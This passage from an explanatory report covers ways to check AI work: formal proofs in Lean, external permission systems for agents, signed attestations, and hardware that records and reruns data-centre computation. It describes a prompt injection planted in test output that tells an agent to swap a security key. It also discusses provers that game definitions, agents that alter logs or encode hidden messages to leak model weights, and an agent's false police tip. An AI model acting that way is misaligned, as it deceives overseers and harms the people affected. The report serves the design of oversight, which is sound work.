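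That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) made one on purpose in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's formal version replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero. Under that rule, 6 − 20 is 0, so the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 up. Six kernels accepted the proof, which was valid for the formal statement. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 gives the correct sum only for 6.

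In September 2026 OpenAI announced one of its best-known results, a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published both a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch was accidental, and the Lean theorem still stands. But a mathematician who studies the written proof cannot rely on the kernel's check, because the kernel checked a different argument.

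Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks for AI. If people have already put the statement into Lean correctly, the AI only has to find a proof that the kernel accepts, and that proof can differ from the written argument in any way. Translating a whole text faithfully, with all its definitions and arguments, is much harder. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking one short statement, but it means that no program can do that check in every case.

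How much people have to read depends on which definitions are already in mathlib, since human experts have checked those carefully. The table uses 30 seconds per item, as did the earlier calculation for reviewers of agents.

| Statement | Lean code to read | Time at 30 seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 (October release) | 9 lines | Under 5 minutes |
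| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | 47 hours |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines | Over 83 hours |

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that the formal proof by the company Axiom has 43.1 million lines. One person reading all of it at 30 seconds a line would need about 180 working years. Because the kernel checks the proof, a person has only the definitions left to read, which takes little more than a week. Even so, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list.

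Xena treats the proof itself as by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This is reasonable for honest mistakes in a very intricate theorem. The Goldbach example shows why it would be a poor defence against a prover that could choose the definitions to make the proof easy.

Readers must also check what a proof assumes. An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a prover could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also lets an author write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Both are easy to find, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. A misleading definition is harder to spot, because it looks like ordinary mathematics.

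Sometimes the written specification is imperfect before anyone translates it into Lean. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". A formal check cannot settle which problem the prize was meant to reward.

### Work without an exact statement

Most work that people give to AI has no statement for a kernel to check, so a person or model has to review it using judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model may have done little better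 than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved that month, so a general lack of ability probably isn't the explanation. The task is difficult partly because the standard is uncertain. If people match the experts' labels only 77% of the time, some pairs probably have no clear answer, and a checker trained on those labels would learn the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge.

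Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that none of them met the standard it expects of employees on any task. People graded the results, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, against 82% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

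A model with this preference is a poor reviewer of its own reports because it would tend to pass them, and might mark down the human work that could have shown what was missing. A second model may not solve the problem if it shares the preference. The kernel has no preferences, so Lean can safely check a proof by the same AI that helped write the kernel.

### How far this reaches into ordinary software

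A computer program can have an exact specification too. Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. In March 2026, de Moura's slides for a talk titled *Lean* (2026) described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct. De Moura noted that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

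Compression suits formal proof because its main requirement fits in one sentence: decompressing a compressed file must return the original. Even this simple specification is incomplete, because a program that returns every file unchanged would satisfy it. Whoever writes the specification has to notice this and add a requirement about size.

A more ambitious project began in April 2026, when the makers of the messaging app Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean set out to verify both Signal's rules for protecting messages and the Rust code that implements them. Signal secures the messages of more than 100 million people, according to de Moura's slides for a second talk titled *Lean* (2026). A successful proof would cover only the attacks that the specification describes, so it would not help a user whose unlocked phone had been stolen.

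Con-leche is further evidence that AI can write useful verified software, and it shows that verification need not make a program slow. It checks mathlib with 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel. But con-leche is unusually easy to specify, because its sole requirement is to accept only valid proofs. Programs that deal with people or with poorly documented older systems have requirements that nobody has written down.

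Size is also becoming a problem. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and some in the Lean community have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura writes that the current method of rechecking proofs with outside kernels does not work at that scale. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed. Until they succeed, the largest AI-written proofs may get fewer independent checks than small ones.

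For AI agents, formal proof works best on what an agent produces, such as a piece of code with a clear purpose. An operator can require a valid proof before the code runs, however quickly the agent writes it. The agent's other actions, such as sending an e-mail or submitting a web form, rarely have an exact specification. A proof could still cover the program that enforces the agent's permissions, because "No command on the deny list ever runs" is a short, exact requirement. None of the proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed had such a proof.

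## Permissions stored outside the model

An operator can limit what an agent does without proving anything about the model behind it. Ordinary software outside the model keeps a list of the agent's permissions and compares each action with the list before carrying it out. This check still needs a specification, but that can be as simple as a list of folders the agent may change.

### Why a prompt cannot enforce its own rules

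Operators often put rules in the *prompt*, the text that a model reads before it acts. A rule such as "never edit the payment code" makes the forbidden edit less likely but does not prevent it. The model also reads files, web pages and the output of commands. If a prompt injection in any of these leads the model to treat the rule as no longer in force, nothing else enforces it. Rules can also fail without an attacker, as when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and loses the user's instruction "don't push".

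Developers train models to resist instructions from untrusted sources. This helps, but the model still has to determine which text to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks on commercial coding tools succeeded up to 84% of the time. Security researchers call this kind of failure a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

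Computer scientists faced a similar problem when many people began to share one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes protection as a wall around each object with a guard at the door. Under its principle of *complete mediation*, the system must check every access to every object. The guard relies on its own information about who has permission, so a user's claim to have it isn't enough. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the permission may have changed.

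Under another of their principles, *least privilege*, each user and program gets only the permissions its job requires. For example, an airline may let a reservation agent book seats but not print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right manager.

They also recommended that systems refuse any access that no rule permits. If someone forgets to grant a permission, the system refuses a legitimate request and the user soon complains. If a system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a forgotten prohibition lets bad requests through, and perhaps nobody notices.

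### One request through the check

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources and conclude that systems should check permission when an agent calls a tool, such as a database or an e-mail service. A password issued at the start of a session is not specific enough, because the user who set the task, the agent that chose the action and the software that holds the password may all be different. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

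An example from Bouras and colleagues shows how such a check works. A developer asks a coding agent to fix failing tests in a program's login code. The main agent delegates to two other agents, a *runner* that runs the tests and a *patcher* that edits the code. An attacker has planted a note in the test output with instructions to replace a security key with one the attacker knows. The runner mistakes the note for a genuine message.

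1. The runner proposes to write the new key to a file. It cannot do this itself, because the *host*, the ordinary software that runs the agents, carries out all their actions.
2. The host identifies the agent that made the request and looks up its permissions. The runner may read the test files and run the tests, but only the patcher may change the code.
3. The host compares the request, including the exact file, with the runner's permissions. It finds no permission to write, so it refuses.
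4. The host records the request and the decision.

Unlike the classifier in Claude Code, the host never has to determine whether the note was malicious or the new key looked dangerous. If the patcher later sends a request to correct the faulty line of code, the host allows it.

Some systems can also ask a person at the third step. In *Agent libOS* (2026), each permission has one of three effects: allow, ask or deny. A person's approval is only one of the conditions for an action, so it does not give the agent general permission.

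Popular tools for building agents often leave out part of this check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can use, but by default none applies a fixed rule to the details of each call, so an agent with access to a payment tool might pay the wrong account. In a test, LangChain carried out an unauthorised payout under its default settings, while a separate program that checked the details blocked the same payout.

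### The CapScope experiment

Bouras and colleagues built and tested a permission system called CapScope. Before the agents open any project files, a language model receives only the developer's request and the file names, and predicts which permissions the task will need. The host checks this prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the whole task, so nothing the agents read later can raise it. When the main agent delegates work, the host gives the new agent only permissions within that limit.

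The experiment used five small programs, each with one bug. The researchers planted an instruction in one of five places, such as the project's documentation or the test output, and ran each combination of program and place three times. This gave 75 runs for each of four permission systems. The planted instructions called for ordinary-looking actions that the repair did not need, such as running one of the project's own utilities.

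| Permissions | Runs with the planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden commands and files | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list of permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

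The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as reading password files, but not the planted actions. The shared list worked better because it removed permissions the task did not need. But because one agent had to edit the code, the shared list allowed every agent to edit it, including any that had read the planted instruction.

CapScope did not make the model harder to fool. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the host stopped it in all but three. Those three failures occurred because some permissions were broader than the work required. With only 75 runs, the true failure rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The study also used only one model, and a large project would probably need more permissions that are hard to predict.

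The difference between 68 and 72 completed repairs is small enough to be chance, but two of CapScope's seven failures were false alarms in which it withheld a permission the patcher needed. In two others, the runner found the right correction but the main agent did not pass it to the patcher. The other three repairs passed their tests but ran out of time.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) provides newer evidence from a similar system that also issues permissions for each request and keeps them outside the model. The system reduced successful attacks in every setting tested and eliminated them in both evaluations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In a smaller test, it blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work. A comparison system that limited only how long and how much an agent could act let eight calls through before the agent reached the limit.

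In CapScope, a model drafts the specification, and nobody reviewed it in the experiment by Bouras and colleagues. A developer could probably review it in under a minute, because the specification for a small repair might allow the agents only to read the project, change one folder and run two programs. That would take far less reading than reviewing every action, and the developer could correct any limit that was too broad or too narrow.

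### Does a check that doubles the time slow the agents?

CapScope's agents never waited for a person, so human review did not slow them. But they took 316 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds without restrictions.

Looking up permissions probably accounts for very little of the difference. Rhodes and Kang's gateway, which also checks and records each action, added 4.4% to the time for batches of tasks running at once. CapScope's agents lost time after refusals because the model often tried again. It proposed the planted action in 34 runs, and in 27 of them it did so repeatedly. Setting up permissions for each agent may also have added time, but the logs do not record the time for each cause separately.

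A few very long runs also raised the average. Five reached the limit of 900 seconds, and without them the mean would be

(75 × 316 − 5 × 900) / 70 ≈ 274 seconds.

The median for all 75 runs was 208 seconds. Every run contained a planted instruction, so the figure of 316 seconds comes from agents under attack, and ordinary work might take less time.

CapScope decides whether each action is within the agent's permissions, so the delay it causes is better described as a side effect of checking than as the means of oversight. The delay also doesn't depend on how many reviewers are available. An operator could make up the lost output by running about twice as many agents. If people had to approve each action, doubling the number of prompts would also require doubling the number of reviewers.

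The delay still matters, since the extra agents cost money and a developer waits twice as long for any one repair. Many Claude Code users turned off approval prompts to avoid interruptions, and operators might turn off CapScope for similar reasons. One remedy would be to stop an agent after a few refusals and alert a person. Bouras and colleagues suggest that a user who rejected the first bad request could end the cycle of retries, but they did not measure how much time this would save.

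### Evidence from someone other than the agent

A list of permissions can show that an agent may release new software, but not that a particular version has passed its tests. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that high-risk actions require *attestations*, signed statements in which independent services confirm certain facts. The proposal is based on how institutions supervise professionals. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a check for dangerous drug interactions, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

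For a software release, the process has four steps:

1. The agent tells a central program, the *hub*, that it wants to release the software. The hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from the testing service, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
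3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must have approved it, and there must be no unresolved comments or serious security flaws.
4. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a pass for that one action. It records the decision in a log that reveals later changes.

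The agent cannot forge a test result, because it doesn't have the testing service's signing key. It also can't reuse a statement from an earlier release, because the identifier would not match. But the hub can confirm only that a service signed a statement, not that the statement is true. A true statement may also become false before it expires. Salfeld-Nebgen provides a working demonstration of the system but no measured miss rate.

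This check is only as fast as its slowest source of evidence. A testing service can report automatically, but if the two reviewers are people, the release has to wait for them. That may be acceptable for one release a day, but not for each of the thousands of smaller actions that lead up to it. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting evidence may be too burdensome for routine work.

The operator must also decide in advance which actions are high-risk. A rule that every report to the police needs a signed statement from a human witness would have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia. But to apply that rule, the software would have had to recognise that this web form went to the police.

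### Apple's recording indicator

A check in the host works only as long as nobody has tampered with the host. Similarly, if a phone's operating system controls both the microphone and the recording indicator, an attacker who takes over the system can record without showing the indicator.

Apple has moved this check below the operating system. Its *Secure Exclaves* process camera and microphone data in isolation from the rest of the device (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*). They have their own small operating system, and a monitor with higher privileges than the main operating system's kernel keeps their memory separate.

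The exclaves have two modes. In *ambient mode*, a device might listen for a particular sound or look for a familiar face. The exclave sends the main operating system only a simple result, such as a match with an enrolled user, and discards the raw audio and video. In *active mode*, the full recording can leave the exclave, but only after a component called the Exclave Indicator Controller confirms that the indicator is on and has been visible for long enough.

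How Apple confirms this depends on the device. On HomeView, the controller operates a light directly and makes sure that it is bright enough. Recent iPhones show the indicator on the screen, so another exclave checks that its pixels are bright enough and that nearby pixels do not obscure it. Apple says a related design for the MacBook Neo's camera is meant to stop even software with the highest macOS privileges from using the camera without lighting the indicator.

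*Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's stated aim of giving users a "tamper-resistant signal whenever their sensors are fully active". If the design works, even an AI agent with complete control of the operating system could not make a full recording without showing the signal. No person has to approve the recording, and the only necessary wait is the short time the signal must be visible.

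The guarantee does not cover whether anyone looked at the indicator, whether the user wanted the recording, or whether the app kept it private afterwards. A video call that the user asked for and a recording that an agent started without permission produce the same indicator, so the user can tell them apart only by noticing it and knowing what the device should be doing. The protection itself may also have weaknesses. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) reports that researchers plan to present work questioning how well exclaves protect the indicator lights.

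This check can run so far below the agent because its specification involves only a few measurable facts about brightness and time. CapScope's is more complex, since the host must identify which agent is acting and which files its job involves. Checking whether the user wanted the recording would require information that neither the hardware nor the operating system has.

### When every step is permitted

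Suppose a company's agent may read customer records to answer questions and may e-mail suppliers to order parts. Both permissions are reasonable. If the agent reads a customer's record and e-mails it to a supplier, a host that checks each action separately will allow both steps, although nobody authorised the agent to share customer data.

CapScope has the same limitation, because an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy private data between them. An agent with permission to run a project's tests can also run the project's code. Bouras and colleagues therefore also recommend sandboxes and controls on the flow of data.

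Attestation does not solve the problem either. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could divide a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules, much as a doctor could follow every procedure while prescribing a drug for an improper purpose. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps in the research they reviewed.

Some combinations are simple enough to forbid in advance. A host can keep a running total of an agent's payments, as a broker does with a customer's orders, and refuse any more once the agent has spent its budget. AGENTCAP can prevent an agent from using two permissions together, and in one test it blocked both forbidden combinations. Other systems label confidential data and track where it goes, which could stop the e-mail to the supplier.

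But the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 permissions, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most are harmless, and whether a particular one is acceptable may depend on the task. The agent in the example might have a good reason to send a supplier a customer's address if the supplier is shipping the part directly to the customer.

A complete record at least lets someone examine the whole sequence later, and it takes little storage. Rhodes and Kang report that a record of eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes. If each action produced one event, the 1,200 agents in the earlier calculation, which together take 72,000 actions an hour, would generate only about 10 megabytes an hour. Rhodes and Kang's software can also check the record automatically, but it tests whether each action had a valid permission, so the e-mail to the supplier would pass again.

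To find the problem, a reviewer would have to compare the sequence with what the person who set the task wanted to achieve. The record can help only if someone wrote that goal down.

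## Hardware that records and rechecks what an AI data centre computes

An agent's log is good evidence only if nobody has altered it. An outside auditor usually has to trust the company on this point, and an agent with enough access could change a log to hide what it did. Several groups have therefore designed hardware that would make a data centre's records hard to falsify and let outsiders check them against what the computers did.

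One of the most complete designs is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya imagines that rival states have agreed to limit their AI work and want to check on each other. The *prover* owns a data centre and must show the *verifier* that it kept the rules. Neither trusts the other's chips, and the prover wants to keep its models and its customers' data secret.

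Cankaya assumes that the prover is a *covert adversary*, which will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. The system therefore has to make detection likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk, but it doesn't have to prevent every violation. An AI company and a regulator could take the same roles, though they would probably need fewer precautions than two hostile states.

### From network traffic to hashes

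When a customer sends a question to an AI model, the request reaches a group of AI chips through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The system would record this in five steps:

1. A *network tap*, a device attached to the cable, copies everything that passes in either direction.
2. The tap computes a *hash* of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short string that a standard formula derives from the data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one.
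3. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. Each is a *commitment*, because the prover cannot later substitute a different version of the traffic without the hash failing to match.
4. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of what the tap sent. The prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap revealed nothing else.
5. The prover keeps the full traffic and a *manifest*, which lists what each stretch of it contains, such as a model's answer or a file download.

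The tap has fixed circuits instead of software, so an AI agent in the data centre could not reprogram it. The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones. In the simplest splitter, for example, the glass cores of two fibres are fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

A dishonest prover could still hide messages in the traffic, such as in the exact timing of packets or in the arbitrary numbers that label each connection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, add an *active warden*, a device that overwrites these numbers with random ones and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Each side's device commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the warden uses a combination of the two so that neither side can choose the random numbers.

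### The audit

Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must then deliver the matching data to an *auditing environment*, an isolated room of computers inside its own facility. At least three small clusters there receive the same data. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.

Each cluster checks that the data matches the hash. It then runs the declared model again on the recorded input, compares the result with the recorded output, and checks whether the computation followed the agreed rules, such as using only models on an approved list. The clusters release a verdict only if they agree. If the checks pass, the verifier learns only that they passed. If any fail, the verdict can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

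Rerunning a large model to check a recorded output takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to verify completely. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted device give the chip the input but withhold the recorded output. A sabotaged chip then can't fake a match, because it has no access to the output it would need to copy.

If the prover cannot supply data that matches the hash, it has failed the audit. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to interpret. The prover may have lied about the workload, but a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit could also have changed the output. If the verifier accepts such excuses too easily, cheating becomes safer, and if it treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how they will investigate, but does not specify a procedure.

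### Why the tap does not judge

Cankaya separates recording evidence from evaluating it mainly for security. Deciding whether a workload broke a rule takes complex software, which has weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. The tap sits on a live cable that carries secret data, so it should do as little as possible. The evaluation happens in a small room that guards can watch closely.

The separation also allows the rules to change without new hardware. An auditor can recheck last year's records with this year's software, so anyone who cheats has to avoid detection by software that doesn't exist yet.

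Auditing stored data on separate machines also hardly slows the AI system, because no request waits for a verdict. The taps hash traffic as it passes, and the warden holds each packet for roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds. However, the audit cannot stop anything, and it may detect an irreversible act only months after the damage.

### What a 1% sample finds and what it costs

Suppose a day's records include 100 unauthorised workloads. As with the human reviewers earlier, recomputing 1% of the records gives a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and recomputing 5% gives a 99.4% chance. If the audit misses half of the unauthorised workloads it examines, the chances of detecting at least one fall to 39% and 92%.

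We can estimate how much computing the reruns need from Cankaya's example of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and about 17 billion requests a day. The table assumes that a rerun takes as much computing as the original and that all three clusters do the rerun.

| Requests recomputed each day | Chance of finding at least one of 100 | GPUs needed | Share of the data centre |
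|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million (5%) | 99.4% | 30,000 | 15% |
| 170 million (1%) | 63% | 6,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 57,000 | Less than 1 | Almost none |

Cankaya thinks the whole system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A 5% sample would exceed even the 10% limit.

The last row is closer to what Cankaya has in mind. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre is. The checks take little computing, but 0.1% of 17 billion daily requests is 17 million. Such an audit could catch a state that diverts a noticeable share of its chips to forbidden work. It would almost certainly miss a hundred bad requests, and an agent needs far fewer than that to send a false police tip.

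### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

The audit works only if an honest rerun matches the original, and with AI models it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. AI chips split long sums into pieces, and the order in which they add the pieces can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, with random choice switched off.

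Karvonen and colleagues handle these differences statistically. To choose each *token* (a word or part of a word), a model gives every candidate a score. The software then adds random noise and picks the highest total. If the operator and the verifier generate the noise from the same starting number, or *seed*, they get identical noise. More than 98% of tokens then match. For the others, the verifier calculates

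gap = (highest total in the rerun) − (total in the rerun for the token the operator reported).

A small gap means two candidates were nearly tied, so rounding could have changed the winner. If the gaps are too large on average, the operator probably used a different model or different settings. With only 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could almost always detect an operator that had saved money by storing the model's numbers in 4 bits.

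If small differences are tolerated, an operator could encode a hidden message by choosing between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They calculate that faking hardware failures at the normal rate would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

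An exact match would close this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of the differences are predictable. A rerun gives identical bits if the verifier knows the type of chip, the exact model, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to record one extra number per step.

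Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's AI chips on ordinary processors. For a small model, Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in the most complicated part of the calculation. The verifier therefore may not need the same chips as the prover. But the program does not yet handle training, other companies' chips, or the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use. An operator would also have to avoid a few software routines that add numbers in a truly unpredictable order.

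### Rules in a sealed box beside the chip

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, would move the check much closer to the computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*. ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, commissioned the work, and Ammann and Dalrymple are co-authors.

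The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data that passes between them. It can sign statements such as "this model took less than a given amount of computing to train" without revealing the exact amount. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its signing key and can permanently disable the AI chip.

A FlexHEG can also enforce rules. For example, it could block a large job that lacks a valid licence, or halt the training of a model that scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It would then provide oversight that both checks and slows, whereas MIRI's system only checks.

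| | MIRI's design | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Position | On cables into groups of chips | In an enclosure with one or more chips |
| Evidence | Hashes of network traffic | Signed statements about the computation |
| Time of the check | Afterwards, on a random sample | During the computation or afterwards |
| Can block a workload | No | Yes, if the rules say so |
| Both sides must trust the same processor | No | Yes |

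The last row is Cankaya's main reason for a different approach. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can compromise a chip by changing its chemical make-up during manufacture, without altering its visible layout. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. FlexHEG's supporters would publish the whole design and let all parties monitor the supply chain, but a guarantee processor must do far more than a nuclear inspector's detector.

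Devices on the network could also be ready sooner than new on-chip mechanisms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that new mechanisms on AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, while devices elsewhere in the data centre might take only months of focused effort. However, FlexHEG need not wait for entirely new chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider retrofitted hardware, changes to existing firmware, and a network card that would do the guarantee processor's job.

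Harack and colleagues concluded that in 2025 states could not verify compliance with rules about data centre computing, but that they could after five years of serious work. They describe producing the commitments with either network hardware, as MIRI's design does, or *confidential computing*, a feature of some leading AI chips that protects data during processing and can prove which software is running. A data centre could use both, so that a flaw in one would not undermine the other.

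They would also judge the evidence in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Cankaya prefers an auditing room in each monitored facility because sensitive data then never leaves the building, even encrypted. But each additional room is a place where secrets could leak, and Cankaya treats the choice as unsettled.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), an older survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from what an AI can control in military drones and similar machines. To confirm that a person decides when a drone fires, inspectors would examine only the firing subsystem, which Mittelsteadt calls a *verification zone*, and trace where its commands come from. The rest of the drone could stay secret, but inspectors would assume that any command from a secret part might come from an AI. They would later use a hash of the approved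 software to detect changes to it.

This comes closer to checking authorisation than MIRI's recomputation does, because it tests who can give a particular order. It is feasible because firing a weapon is a single function that inspectors can locate. An office agent with access to e-mail, files and a web browser has no such single function.

### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has built the complete MIRI system or a finished FlexHEG. Many of the parts exist, though mostly for other purposes.

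| Part | State of development | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use; Deutsche Börse has 60 tapping devices on its Frankfurt exchange network | Negligible delay |
| Active warden | Rice University researchers built one from a programmable switch in 2020; nobody has built the hardwired version Cankaya wants | Handles 100 gigabits a second |
| Gateway that combines tap and warden | A design and a small software simulation | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration |
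| Statistical rerun | Open-source software by Karvonen and colleagues | No extra work for the operator |
| Exact rerun | Cankaya's program, tested on a small model | Roughly 30 processors or more for 3,200 requests a day to a large model |
| FlexHEG | Concept | Several years of development |

Storing the text that an AI data centre sends out is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out at most 1,260 petabytes of text in a year. That would fill 45,000 hard drives, which at €500 each would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Compression and less wasteful formats could reduce the storage needed by a factor of a hundred or more.

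Some basic engineering questions remain. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is working on a device that hashes the traffic from a tap. It explains in *Network Traffic Hashing* that it must first decide what to hash, which could be anything from every signal on the cable to the reassembled message. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only the running of finished models. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data with one another, and engineers don't yet know whether those connections would still work if a splitter diverted some of the light.

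A tap also records only what crosses the cable. The prover could run a secret workload and send the results out by radio or through the power lines, so Cankaya's design needs guards, filters and jammers too. Cankaya suggests detecting secret work inside the chips with *memory challenges*, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests pieces of it back within a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. No one has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network.

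*Zero-knowledge proofs* might one day replace the auditing room. They show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data in it, but they take a lot of computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a system that needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Another system takes 803 seconds to prove one request to a fairly small model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day, enough for a sparse audit. Proving 1% of the requests in Cankaya's example would take about 1.6 million GPUs, eight times as many as the data centre has.

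None of this helps with a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A reader of the online version of Cankaya's draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* raised this objection and argued that the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but called it more political than technical. The problem matters less for a company checking its own agents, because it knows where its computers are.

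### A perfect record of the wrong act

The main objection to all this hardware is that it checks what an AI computed, not whether the AI behaved well. If a tap had recorded the false police tip in Philadelphia, an audit could have rerun the computation and confirmed, bit for bit, that Claude Haiku 4.5 received the web page and produced that text. The match would not have shown that the tip was false.

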